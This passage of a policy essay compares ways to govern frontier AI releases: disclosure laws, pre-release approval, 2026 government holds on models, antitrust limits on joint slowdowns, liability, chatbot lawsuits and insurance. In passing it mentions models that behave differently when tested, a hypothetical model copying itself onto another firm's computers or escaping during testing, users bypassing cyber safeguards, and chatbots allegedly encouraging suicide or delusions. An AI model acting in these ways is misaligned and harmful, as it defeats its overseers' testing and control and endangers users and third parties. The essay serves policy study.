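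Under any system of fines, the company still decides by commercial criteria, and it can choose to deploy and pay the fine if the gain is large enough. Requiring approval before release moves the decision from the company to a regulator, which can apply a limit that does not depend on the company's profit.

Requiring approval before deployment delays safe models as well as dangerous ones. Suppose a review takes three months, each delay costs the public $200 million in lost benefits, and one model in ten has a dangerous fault. Reviewing ten models then costs $2 billion and prevents $500 million of expected harm. If a one-week check could clear the nine safe models and hold only the faulty one for the full three months, the cost would fall to about $340 million. Real checks clear some dangerous models and hold some safe ones, so the case for approval depends on how well the regulator can tell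 them apart.

### What the law requires at release

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more power over frontier models than any American AI statute. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, secure it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

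These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need the Commission's permission to launch a general-purpose model, so the Commission may find a problem only after people have started using the model.

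California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new model by the time it launches. They must also report critical incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days and regularly send that office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Google's launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card would probably have broken this law had it been in force.

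The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. In the example, that is 0.5% of the company's gain, so the company would not delay the release even if it were sure to be fined. The law also penalises a company for breaking its own framework, which gives the company a reason to promise less. This is a serious concern because Zhu found that developers often weaken their commitments.

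New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to California's law. The act gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

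SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, takes the audit approach. As introduced, the bill would have the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models, and would give certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Certification would be voluntary, and developers could choose their certifier, which would give certifiers a commercial reason to be lenient.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page voluntary agreement that President Trump signed with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes four layers of control that each company promises: monitoring of its models, an internal team to check that monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies have since agreed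 to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026 and to convene the committees by 31 January 2027, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026).

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and no government-appointed auditor. The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

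| Measure | Main design | Can an authority stop a release under it? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disclosure, testing and penalties | Yes, but developers do not need approval first | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure | No | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 (as introduced) | Voluntary audit | No | None for releasing without a certificate |
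| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House Accord | Voluntary audit | No | None |

### The American holds of June 2026

The US government used none of these measures when it held back Anthropic and OpenAI models in June 2026. It issued an order to Anthropic and made a request to OpenAI.

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*).

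The government worried that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers two weeks later. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

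The likely legal basis for the order was a 2018 export control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to companies that sell chips to China, but had never sent one this broad. It did not publish the order or its reasons.

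Because of this secrecy, outsiders could not tell whether the government based its decision on safety. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Harris and Cho (2026), in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, report that one court permanently blocked a key designation while an appeals court upheld another. Just Security notes that some observers suspected the June order was part of the same dispute.

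OpenAI's experience is some evidence against that suspicion. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and Altman told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer", the Miami Herald reported. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI made it generally available on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

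A White House official later said that "no such permission is required or granted". The official cited an executive order of 2 June that bars mandatory federal licensing of AI models, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

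OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but the request came about two weeks after the government had forced its main rival's best models off the market. OpenAI said publicly that a staggered release was not its preferred method. Without the request, it would presumably have launched GPT-5.6 widely in June, so the government's concern seems to have determined the timing.

These holds show that the government can delay a commercially valuable model, even when its developer is preparing to sell shares. But they are a poor way to regulate, because developers cannot prepare for a standard they have never seen. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) reports that in October the administration still had not published its framework for frontier models.

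### Proposals from late 2026

Some developers have asked for binding rules, but they disagree about whether the rules should include a veto over deployment. OpenAI proposed regulation under which an outside evaluator could not block a deployment. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's that would let the government block or reverse deployments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this as a sharp difference between the companies.

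In November Amodei extended Anthropic's proposal to decisions that developers make long before a release. Mynavi News (2026), a Japanese outlet, describes his five principles for legislation:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before general release, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency or a licensed outsider would test and audit each model. If the risk was unacceptable, the authorities could block its training, internal use or release through a clear procedure.
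3. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The regulator could extend the wait.
5. The authorities could block training or deployment if a model reached a set level of capability without safety and security to match.

None of the measures in the table above gives an authority the power to stop a training run. That power could prevent a theft of model weights or a model's escape during testing, whereas a veto over general release would come too late to prevent either.

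The fourth principle would need careful drafting, because AI already helps with much routine work on new models. *Anthropic CEO'su Amodei, yapay zeka mevzuatı için 5 ilke*, a Turkish news report, summarises Amodei's distinction between models writing code to filter training data, as they have for years, and a model building its successor without human supervision, and that successor doing the same. Legislators would have to draw a line between these extremes, and developers would have an incentive to describe their work as routine.

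Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, collected several criticisms. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, thinks that even the longer waits are too short and would let AI progress accelerate dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, likes many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He points out that the company's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would override some state laws. It would also stop the government from blocking dangerous models unless they threatened imminent catastrophe.

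In September, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

The bill and Amodei's plan differ in what happens if the government does nothing. Under Amodei's plan, a developer can generally continue unless the authorities find a reason to stop it. Under the bill, development stays paused until Congress and the regulators finish their work, which gives AI companies a strong reason to help them finish it. An unrelated political dispute could also prolong the pause for years, while patients and scientists wait for useful systems. The permanent ban would require a legal test for superintelligence, but the word has no agreed technical definition.

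Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers share capability thresholds. If every developer had to stop at the same threshold, none would fall behind its competitors by stopping. But developers that agreed on such a threshold among themselves could break competition law.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits American companies from agreeing to restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models by three months, their customers would wait longer for better products, and the companies would face less pressure to cut prices. Courts treat some agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering their benefits. Executives can go to prison, and injured customers can claim three times their losses. European law has a similar prohibition.

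Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court held that nobody can justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Encouragement from officials may not be a defence either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Court held that government employees' knowledge of an oil price-fixing scheme did not make it legal, because Congress had not authorised it.

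Companies have also used joint slowdowns to avoid safety work. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce air pollution, and the carmakers settled without admitting the accusation. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. An AI developer that was behind on security might want a similar agreement.

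Each company can still slow down on its own, as Anthropic did in November. Rivals can usually jointly ask Congress for a law that binds them all. They can also write technical safety standards together with less legal risk, because a 1993 statute requires courts to weigh the benefits of certain joint standards before ruling them illegal. But a shared delay is safest legally if Congress imposes it or exempts it from competition law. Regulation would therefore help a developer that wants to wait by binding its rivals and removing the need for an agreement with them.

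### Drug approval after 1962

American drug regulation moved from disclosure to approval over about half a century. A 1906 law required honest labels. From 1938 companies also had to submit evidence of safety, but they could begin selling a new drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Since 1962 they have also had to prove that a new drug works and wait for the agency to approve it before selling it.

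The change followed the thalidomide disaster. The American company Merrell applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer in charge, repeatedly rejected the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. By the end of 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States.

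Merrell gave unapproved thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called research. A 1962 law therefore tightened control of drug trials as well as sales. An AI developer could avoid an approval rule in the same way by giving selected customers early access to a model.

The delay also had drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after 1962, and estimated that consumers lost more than they gained. His critics replied that the decline had begun earlier and that introductions fell in Britain too, though less sharply.

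Practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, shows how hard it is to calculate the number of deaths caused by slow drug approval. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated in the 1970s that it could save 10,000 American lives a year. Doctors then discovered that it damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal tissue, and the manufacturer withdrew it from general use. Slow approval protected Americans from practolol, but it probably also caused deaths by delaying safer drugs of the same type.

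In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the FDA agreed to deadlines for its reviews. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the resulting faster approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs led to the loss of at most 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed some of their data. The 1992 reform suggests that a well-funded regulator can considerably shorten the delay from approval, but that a fixed deadline can lead to the same hurried testing that OpenAI's staff complained about.

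AI models would be harder to approve than drugs. A pill has the same chemistry in a trial and in a pharmacy, but some models can detect when they are being tested and might behave differently in use. The FDA can observe harm in patients who take a drug, while an AI regulator would have to judge whether a model might help someone cause a disaster that has never happened.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has long let aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work, because they know the designs and the agency has too few engineers. Under this system of delegated certification, some Boeing employees checked the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries.

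Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry after Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient competitor. It wanted airlines to be able to move pilots to the new plane without simulator training, and promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. The MAX had new software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. This happened on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

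A 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transportation committee describes how certification failed. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to an unexpected activation of the software within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents who did certification work for the FAA reported undue pressure. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if left unfixed, but let the planes keep flying.

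The FAA had full power to block the MAX but lacked the information to use it before the plane entered service. An AI regulator that relied on developers' test reports would have the same weakness. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over which manufacturers' employees could act for it. Delegation can work, since flying became much safer during decades when the FAA relied on it. But the regulator needs to be able to recognise bad work and hear from the people who did the work.

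The case also shows that penalties have a limit, because even a large potential loss does not deter managers who have convinced themselves that the accident will not happen. Boeing lost about $20 billion through the crashes and the grounding that followed, far more than it could have lost on the simulator training.

### Objections and replies

Regulation can protect the companies it is supposed to control. If approval cost $20 million per model, it would take 0.04% of annual revenue from a company with revenue of $50 billion, but a fifth from a start-up with revenue of $100 million. One response is to exempt small companies. Anthropic's June framework would apply only to developers that exceed both a threshold for computing power and another for revenue or spending (Anthropic, 2026; The Decoder).

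Even with an exemption, a regulator can still become too friendly with the large companies it oversees. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warn that under Amodei's plan, companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Publishing test results and reasons would help outsiders notice this, as would paying assessors from a general levy instead of letting each company hire its own. Neither measure would have exposed the fault in the MAX if Boeing had still withheld its simulator results.

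Governments may also lack the expertise to judge frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that most of what OpenAI's proposal depends on, including standards and qualified assessors, does not exist yet. But the US government tested GPT-5.6 in about two weeks, with OpenAI's experts in Washington to answer questions. The changes OpenAI made to the model are better evidence of the government's technical abilities than Altman's description of them as "impressive", because he had reason to be polite to officials who had just cleared his product. An agency could also start with a few well-understood dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and add others as its methods improve.

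A third worry is that developers will move to countries with weaker rules, though moving would not help a company much if the rules depend on where it sells. The EU's AI Act covers any general-purpose model placed on the European market, including those from California. A developer can still withhold a product from a strict jurisdiction. Meta announced in 2024 that it would not release its multimodal models in the EU. Europeans lost the benefits of those models, which could still cause harm across borders. Developers can escape rules on training more easily than rules on sales, but they would need another location with enough chips and electricity.

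Foreign rivals are the hardest problem, because no American law binds them. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, argued during the June holds that the United States could lose its lead if it restricted access to advanced models, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Trump has used the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

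Amodei's answer is to slow China down too. He wants Congress to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off Chinese companies' remote access to data centres, and prevent them from distilling American models. These measures might preserve enough of a lead for American companies to be careful, but they could also make China less willing to agree to the mutual limits that Amodei also wants.

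The lead would have to be long. If there are six more generations of models, as Häggström assumes, waits of 60 to 90 days for each would add up to 12 to 18 months. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. China also regulates its own developers. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public, although the rules focus on political content and do little to slow research.

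## Liability and insurance

Liability law does not require a company to get approval before releasing a model. The company decides for itself, knowing that if the model injures someone, the victim can sue and a court can order the company to pay.

Liability can turn a safety concern into a commercial one. In the worked example, releasing the faulty model gains the company $200 million but has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm. If the company had to pay for all of that harm, even a manager interested only in profit would wait, because the expected cost of $500 million would exceed the gain.

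Some victims don't sue, and others sue and lose, so a company may not bear all the harm it causes. The company in the example waits only if it expects to bear more than 40% of the harm, so its decision depends heavily on what the law requires victims to prove.

### What a victim has to prove

A victim who sues for negligence must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury. Under strict liability, it does not matter how careful the company was. American courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. In product liability, the victim must prove that the product had a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings.

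| Standard | Must the victim prove carelessness? | Must the victim prove a defect? | Must the victim prove causation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Product liability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | No | No | Yes |

Negligence and product liability differ less than they seem to when the alleged defect is in the design. Many American courts ask whether the company could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost, which is close to asking whether it was careless. Others ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect.

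Negligence and strict liability can lead a company to the same decision but leave different people with the loss. American judges often use Judge Learned Hand's 1947 test, under which a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Waiting costs the company in the example $200 million and prevents $500 million of expected harm, so releasing the model is negligent. If waiting cost $600 million, releasing the model would not be negligent, and the victims of a disaster would get nothing. Under strict liability, the company would still release the model but would have to compensate them.

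Strict liability has a clear advantage for AI because a court does not have to decide how much testing was reasonable for a technology with few settled standards.

### Companies that cannot pay

A court cannot collect money that a company does not have. If the company in the example has only $10 billion, its expected loss is at most 1% of that, or $100 million, so it releases the model. It would need $20 billion in recoverable funds before its expected loss matched its $200 million gain. Economists call a company "judgment-proof" when it cannot pay for the harm it may cause.

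Companies in hazardous industries appear to limit what they pay victims by staying small. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found that small companies had multiplied in hazardous parts of the American economy, apparently because they had few assets for victims to claim.

One remedy is to make companies prove in advance that someone can pay for any damage they cause. Texas did this by requiring oil and gas producers to obtain financial guarantees against environmental damage. Judson Boomhower, in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), found that about 6% of producers left the market immediately, and that these were mostly small and more likely to have poor environmental records. Groundwater contamination and other environmental problems fell sharply. The largest companies, which could already pay for accidents, produced as much as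 before.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimated that commercial insurers would cover at most $20 billion for one company, and considered which AI developers could pay that much. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, but that a sudden bill of that size might bankrupt many of the start-ups. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic.

Trout used financial information from mid-2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. By the time the company filed to go public, its expected value was more than $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The largest start-ups could therefore probably survive a $20 billion judgment now. But a court cannot collect a company's market value, and the share price could collapse after a disaster, just when the company needed to raise money to pay victims.

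### Choosing between liability and regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell gave four conditions for choosing between the two.

Liability works better when companies know more about the risks than regulators do, because companies can act on what they know without convincing an official. AI developers usually know more about their own models than regulators do. But liability can also discourage research into risks, because a company that finds a fault and releases the model anyway has created evidence against itself.

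If a company cannot pay for the harm it causes, liability gives it too little reason to be careful, and regulation works better. AI companies can pay for most injuries to individual users but not for a pandemic.

The case for regulation is stronger where a company might escape a lawsuit because nobody can trace the harm to its model. A chatbot keeps a record of its conversations, so a family can often find out what it told a relative. Someone who builds a biological weapon with open weights on a private computer may leave no such record, and investigators might never learn which model was used.

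Liability tends to cost less to run than regulation when harm is rare, because courts act only when someone sues, while a regulator that approves models has to examine the safe ones too. However, a single complex lawsuit can last for years.

These conditions mostly favour liability when a chatbot harms its users, but for a catastrophe the second and third favour regulation strongly enough to outweigh the other two. Shavell thought societies often need both. A regulator usually sets one standard for many companies, and liability gives the more dangerous ones a reason to do more than the standard requires.

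This combination works only if a company that follows the rules can still be liable. According to Mynavi News, Amodei wants lawmakers to keep existing civil liability, so that a company that complied with AI regulations would still have to pay for harm it caused by failing to take due care.

### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making companies pay for risking harms too large to compensate. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's own loss, when a smaller accident reveals that a company took an uninsurable risk.

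Suppose a faulty model has a 1% chance of causing a $50 billion disaster and a 10% chance of copying itself onto another firm's computers and causing $100 million of damage before engineers stop it. The developer has $10 billion, so $40 billion of the disaster's damage would go unpaid, and the expected unpaid harm is $400 million. If only the smaller accident happened, a court would therefore divide $400 million by the 10% chance of that accident and add the result, $4 billion, to the $100 million of ordinary damages.

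The developer now expects to lose $410 million from the smaller accident and $100 million from the disaster. The total, $510 million, equals the full expected harm from both, so the developer waits. The developer can pay because the court collects the money after an accident that the company survives.

The proposal conflicts with current American law. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or reckless disregard, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's compensation. In the example, they are 40 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. Legislators could relax the malice requirement but could not remove the constitutional limits.

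A court would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen. If expert witnesses' estimates ranged from 0.1% to 5%, the same calculation would give punitive damages of $400 million to $20 billion. Weil can reply that the existing system faces the same uncertainty and sets the price of the uncompensated harm at zero.

The remedy also fails if no smaller accident happens first. The developer can lose at most $10 billion, so in this example the threat works only if the chance of a smaller accident is more than about 1%. Larger penalties for near misses would also give companies more reason to hide them, which makes incident-reporting laws more important.

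### European law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Customers and bystanders do not have to prove carelessness to claim for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to private property or data.

Victims still have to prove a defect and causation, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is probably true.

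The directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses, and it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Companies can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, except in countries that have removed this defence. It could be important for frontier models, because developers often learn what a model can do only after releasing it.

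A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who have to prove fault, including some victims of discrimination. It would have let courts presume that a company's breach of a relevant duty caused the AI system's harmful output. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and abandoned it in 2025 because it expected no agreement. Victims who have to prove fault still depend on each country's ordinary liability law.

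### The chatbot lawsuits

In the United States, the first major cases concern chatbots that allegedly contributed to suicides. Megan Garcia sued the start-up Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become deeply attached to the start-up's chatbots.

Character.AI argued that its app was a service, so product liability did not apply. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain that a federal court in Florida disagreed in 2025 because the plaintiff, Garcia, alleged harm from the app's design. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* notes that courts traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product. The distinction between design and content also matters for free speech. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes how a court can hold a company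 responsible for a chatbot's default settings and missing safeguards without penalising the ideas it expresses.

The ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let the case continue but did not decide whether the chatbot was defective or caused the death. No court will now decide those questions in this case, because the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four similar cases on undisclosed terms (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

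Nine months later Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. It listed assets and liabilities of $50 million to $100 million each, although investors had once valued it at $2.5 billion, according to The News International's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to $20M disney asset sale*. Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that its founders and dozens of employees had left for Google in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal. The company partly blamed legal problems for its bankruptcy, so liability was a real threat to it. But anyone with a large unpaid claim might now recover little, unless a richer defendant such as Google shares responsibility.

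Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They say that ChatGPT gave him instructions for suicide and that OpenAI put profit before children's safety. OpenAI denies causing his death and blames his "misuse" of the product (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). The company says he had suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT, and that he broke its terms of service by asking about suicide.

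*Raine v. OpenAI* is now one of several coordinated cases in San Francisco about GPT-4o. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a judge approved the coordination early in 2026 and paused the cases until a trial judge was assigned. Around then, Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* noted that the court in *Raine* had not resolved duty, defect or causation. More families have since sued. In October, for example, the parents of an epilepsy patient alleged that ChatGPT had planned her withdrawal from her medication, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

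One of the coordinated cases concerns harm to a third party. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate and his are suing OpenAI separately. In April a federal judge let his estate's case continue alongside hers because the chatbot's role in a murder and in a suicide might raise different questions, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. If Adams's estate wins, developers will have more reason to consider harm to people who never used their products.

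### Lawsuits to halt development

On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The groups want a California court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that they accuse the companies of breaking the state's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems.

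The suit seeks an order instead of compensation, so the companies' ability to pay would not matter. In effect, a judge would set a limit on development, which is closer to regulation than to making companies pay for harm. The groups say they were injured because they had to divert resources from other work to address the danger. The court will first have to decide whether this injury lets them sue, and whether a law about business practices can justify such a broad order.

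State governments have asked for narrower orders. Florida wants a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they follow human values. Florida's request was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* explained that the non-profits' suit had changed nothing for users of existing products.

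### Whether the lawsuits changed the products

Both chatbot companies changed their products after the families sued. In the autumn of 2025, Character.AI said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls, which the Raines had asked the court to require, and stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18. In February 2026 it also removed GPT-4o from its consumer app.

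The lawsuits probably contributed to these changes, but nobody has shown that they were enough on their own or that the companies would have done nothing without them. California also passed chatbot safety laws in 2025, and parents and child-safety groups were demanding action. These causes are hard to separate because the lawsuits also increased public and political scrutiny (Los Angeles Times, *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens*, 2026).

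The evidence that liability influenced a deployment decision is strongest for Character.AI's age limit. The company lost some of its users by excluding minors, which California's new law on companion chatbots did not require. OpenAI introduced parental controls soon after the Raines sued, and the controls matched one of their demands, but they probably hurt its business much less. The evidence is weakest for the removal of GPT-4o, since OpenAI had newer models to offer in its place.

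Allegations continued after the changes. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, died in April 2026. His parents say that he had asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days earlier and that it never alerted them. They want the court to restrict children's access until an independent party verifies that ChatGPT is safe, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

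The cause of a change is clearer when a court orders it. In August 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to overhaul its social media products for young users and added more than $500 million to a jury's award of $375 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Judge nixes Meta's attempts to quash star witness, key evidence* (2026). Meta is appealing the jury's verdict. No court has yet issued a comparable order against a chatbot company.

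### When insurers improve safety

Insurance can make a company more careful or less careful. An insured company has less to lose from an accident, a problem known as moral hazard. But the insurer pays for accidents, so it has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect the company, charge more for dangerous behaviour, make the company pay part of each loss, or refuse to insure it.

Suppose the law makes the company with $10 billion buy insurance for the first $20 billion of any harm. If the insurer finds the fault, it has to charge at least $200 million more to cover a release now than one after the repair. Releasing now also carries an expected loss of $100 million of the company's own money, because a $50 billion disaster would exceed the policy. The total cost of releasing now would be $300 million for a gain of $200 million, so the company waits.

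If the insurer charges the same premium in both cases, the company still expects to lose only $100 million, and it releases the model. Victims of a disaster would receive $20 billion more, but the insurance would not make a disaster less likely. It would even make the company less careful about accidents costing under $20 billion, because the insurer would pay for all of them.

Trout concludes that insurers are most likely to improve safety when the victims are outsiders and the accidents are rare and very large. Customers already press companies to prevent ordinary product failures, so insurers can add less there. Managers often neglect rare disasters because they expect to leave before one happens, but an insurer can charge for the risk every year. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but about one year in 200, which forces them to study unlikely losses.

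Insurers can also share the cost of safety research. American car insurers jointly fund work that no single driver would have paid for, through an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes.

But insurers also compete with each other, and Trout cites critics who found that some charged too little in order to win customers. Others encouraged companies to complete checklists or hide information, which can reduce lawsuits without reducing accidents. An AI insurer might likewise ask whether a developer has a safety framework without checking whether the developer follows it.

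Insurers are unlikely to cover the largest AI risks without legal intervention. Trout writes that existing policies almost always exclude acts of war, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Many general policies do not mention AI, and courts tend to interpret unclear wording in the customer's favour, so insurers are adding explicit exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard insurance wording in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

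An insurance exclusion can make an AI product safer if the company cannot sell the product without coverage. Otherwise, the company pays for accidents until it runs out of money, and victims bear the remaining losses. Anthropic warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Trout proposes a law requiring the main developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. He would prohibit a developer from insuring itself through a company it controls. He works for an AI insurance company, which could benefit from such a law, though he says the company did not fund the research.

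He thinks the race for customers, overconfidence and unwillingness to pay for research that helps rivals matter more than companies' inability to pay for accidents. He doubts that Altman or Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX and its AI division, would act very differently if each had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. If he is right, making developers financially responsible would not be enough, and the insurer would also have to inspect their models and change their behaviour.

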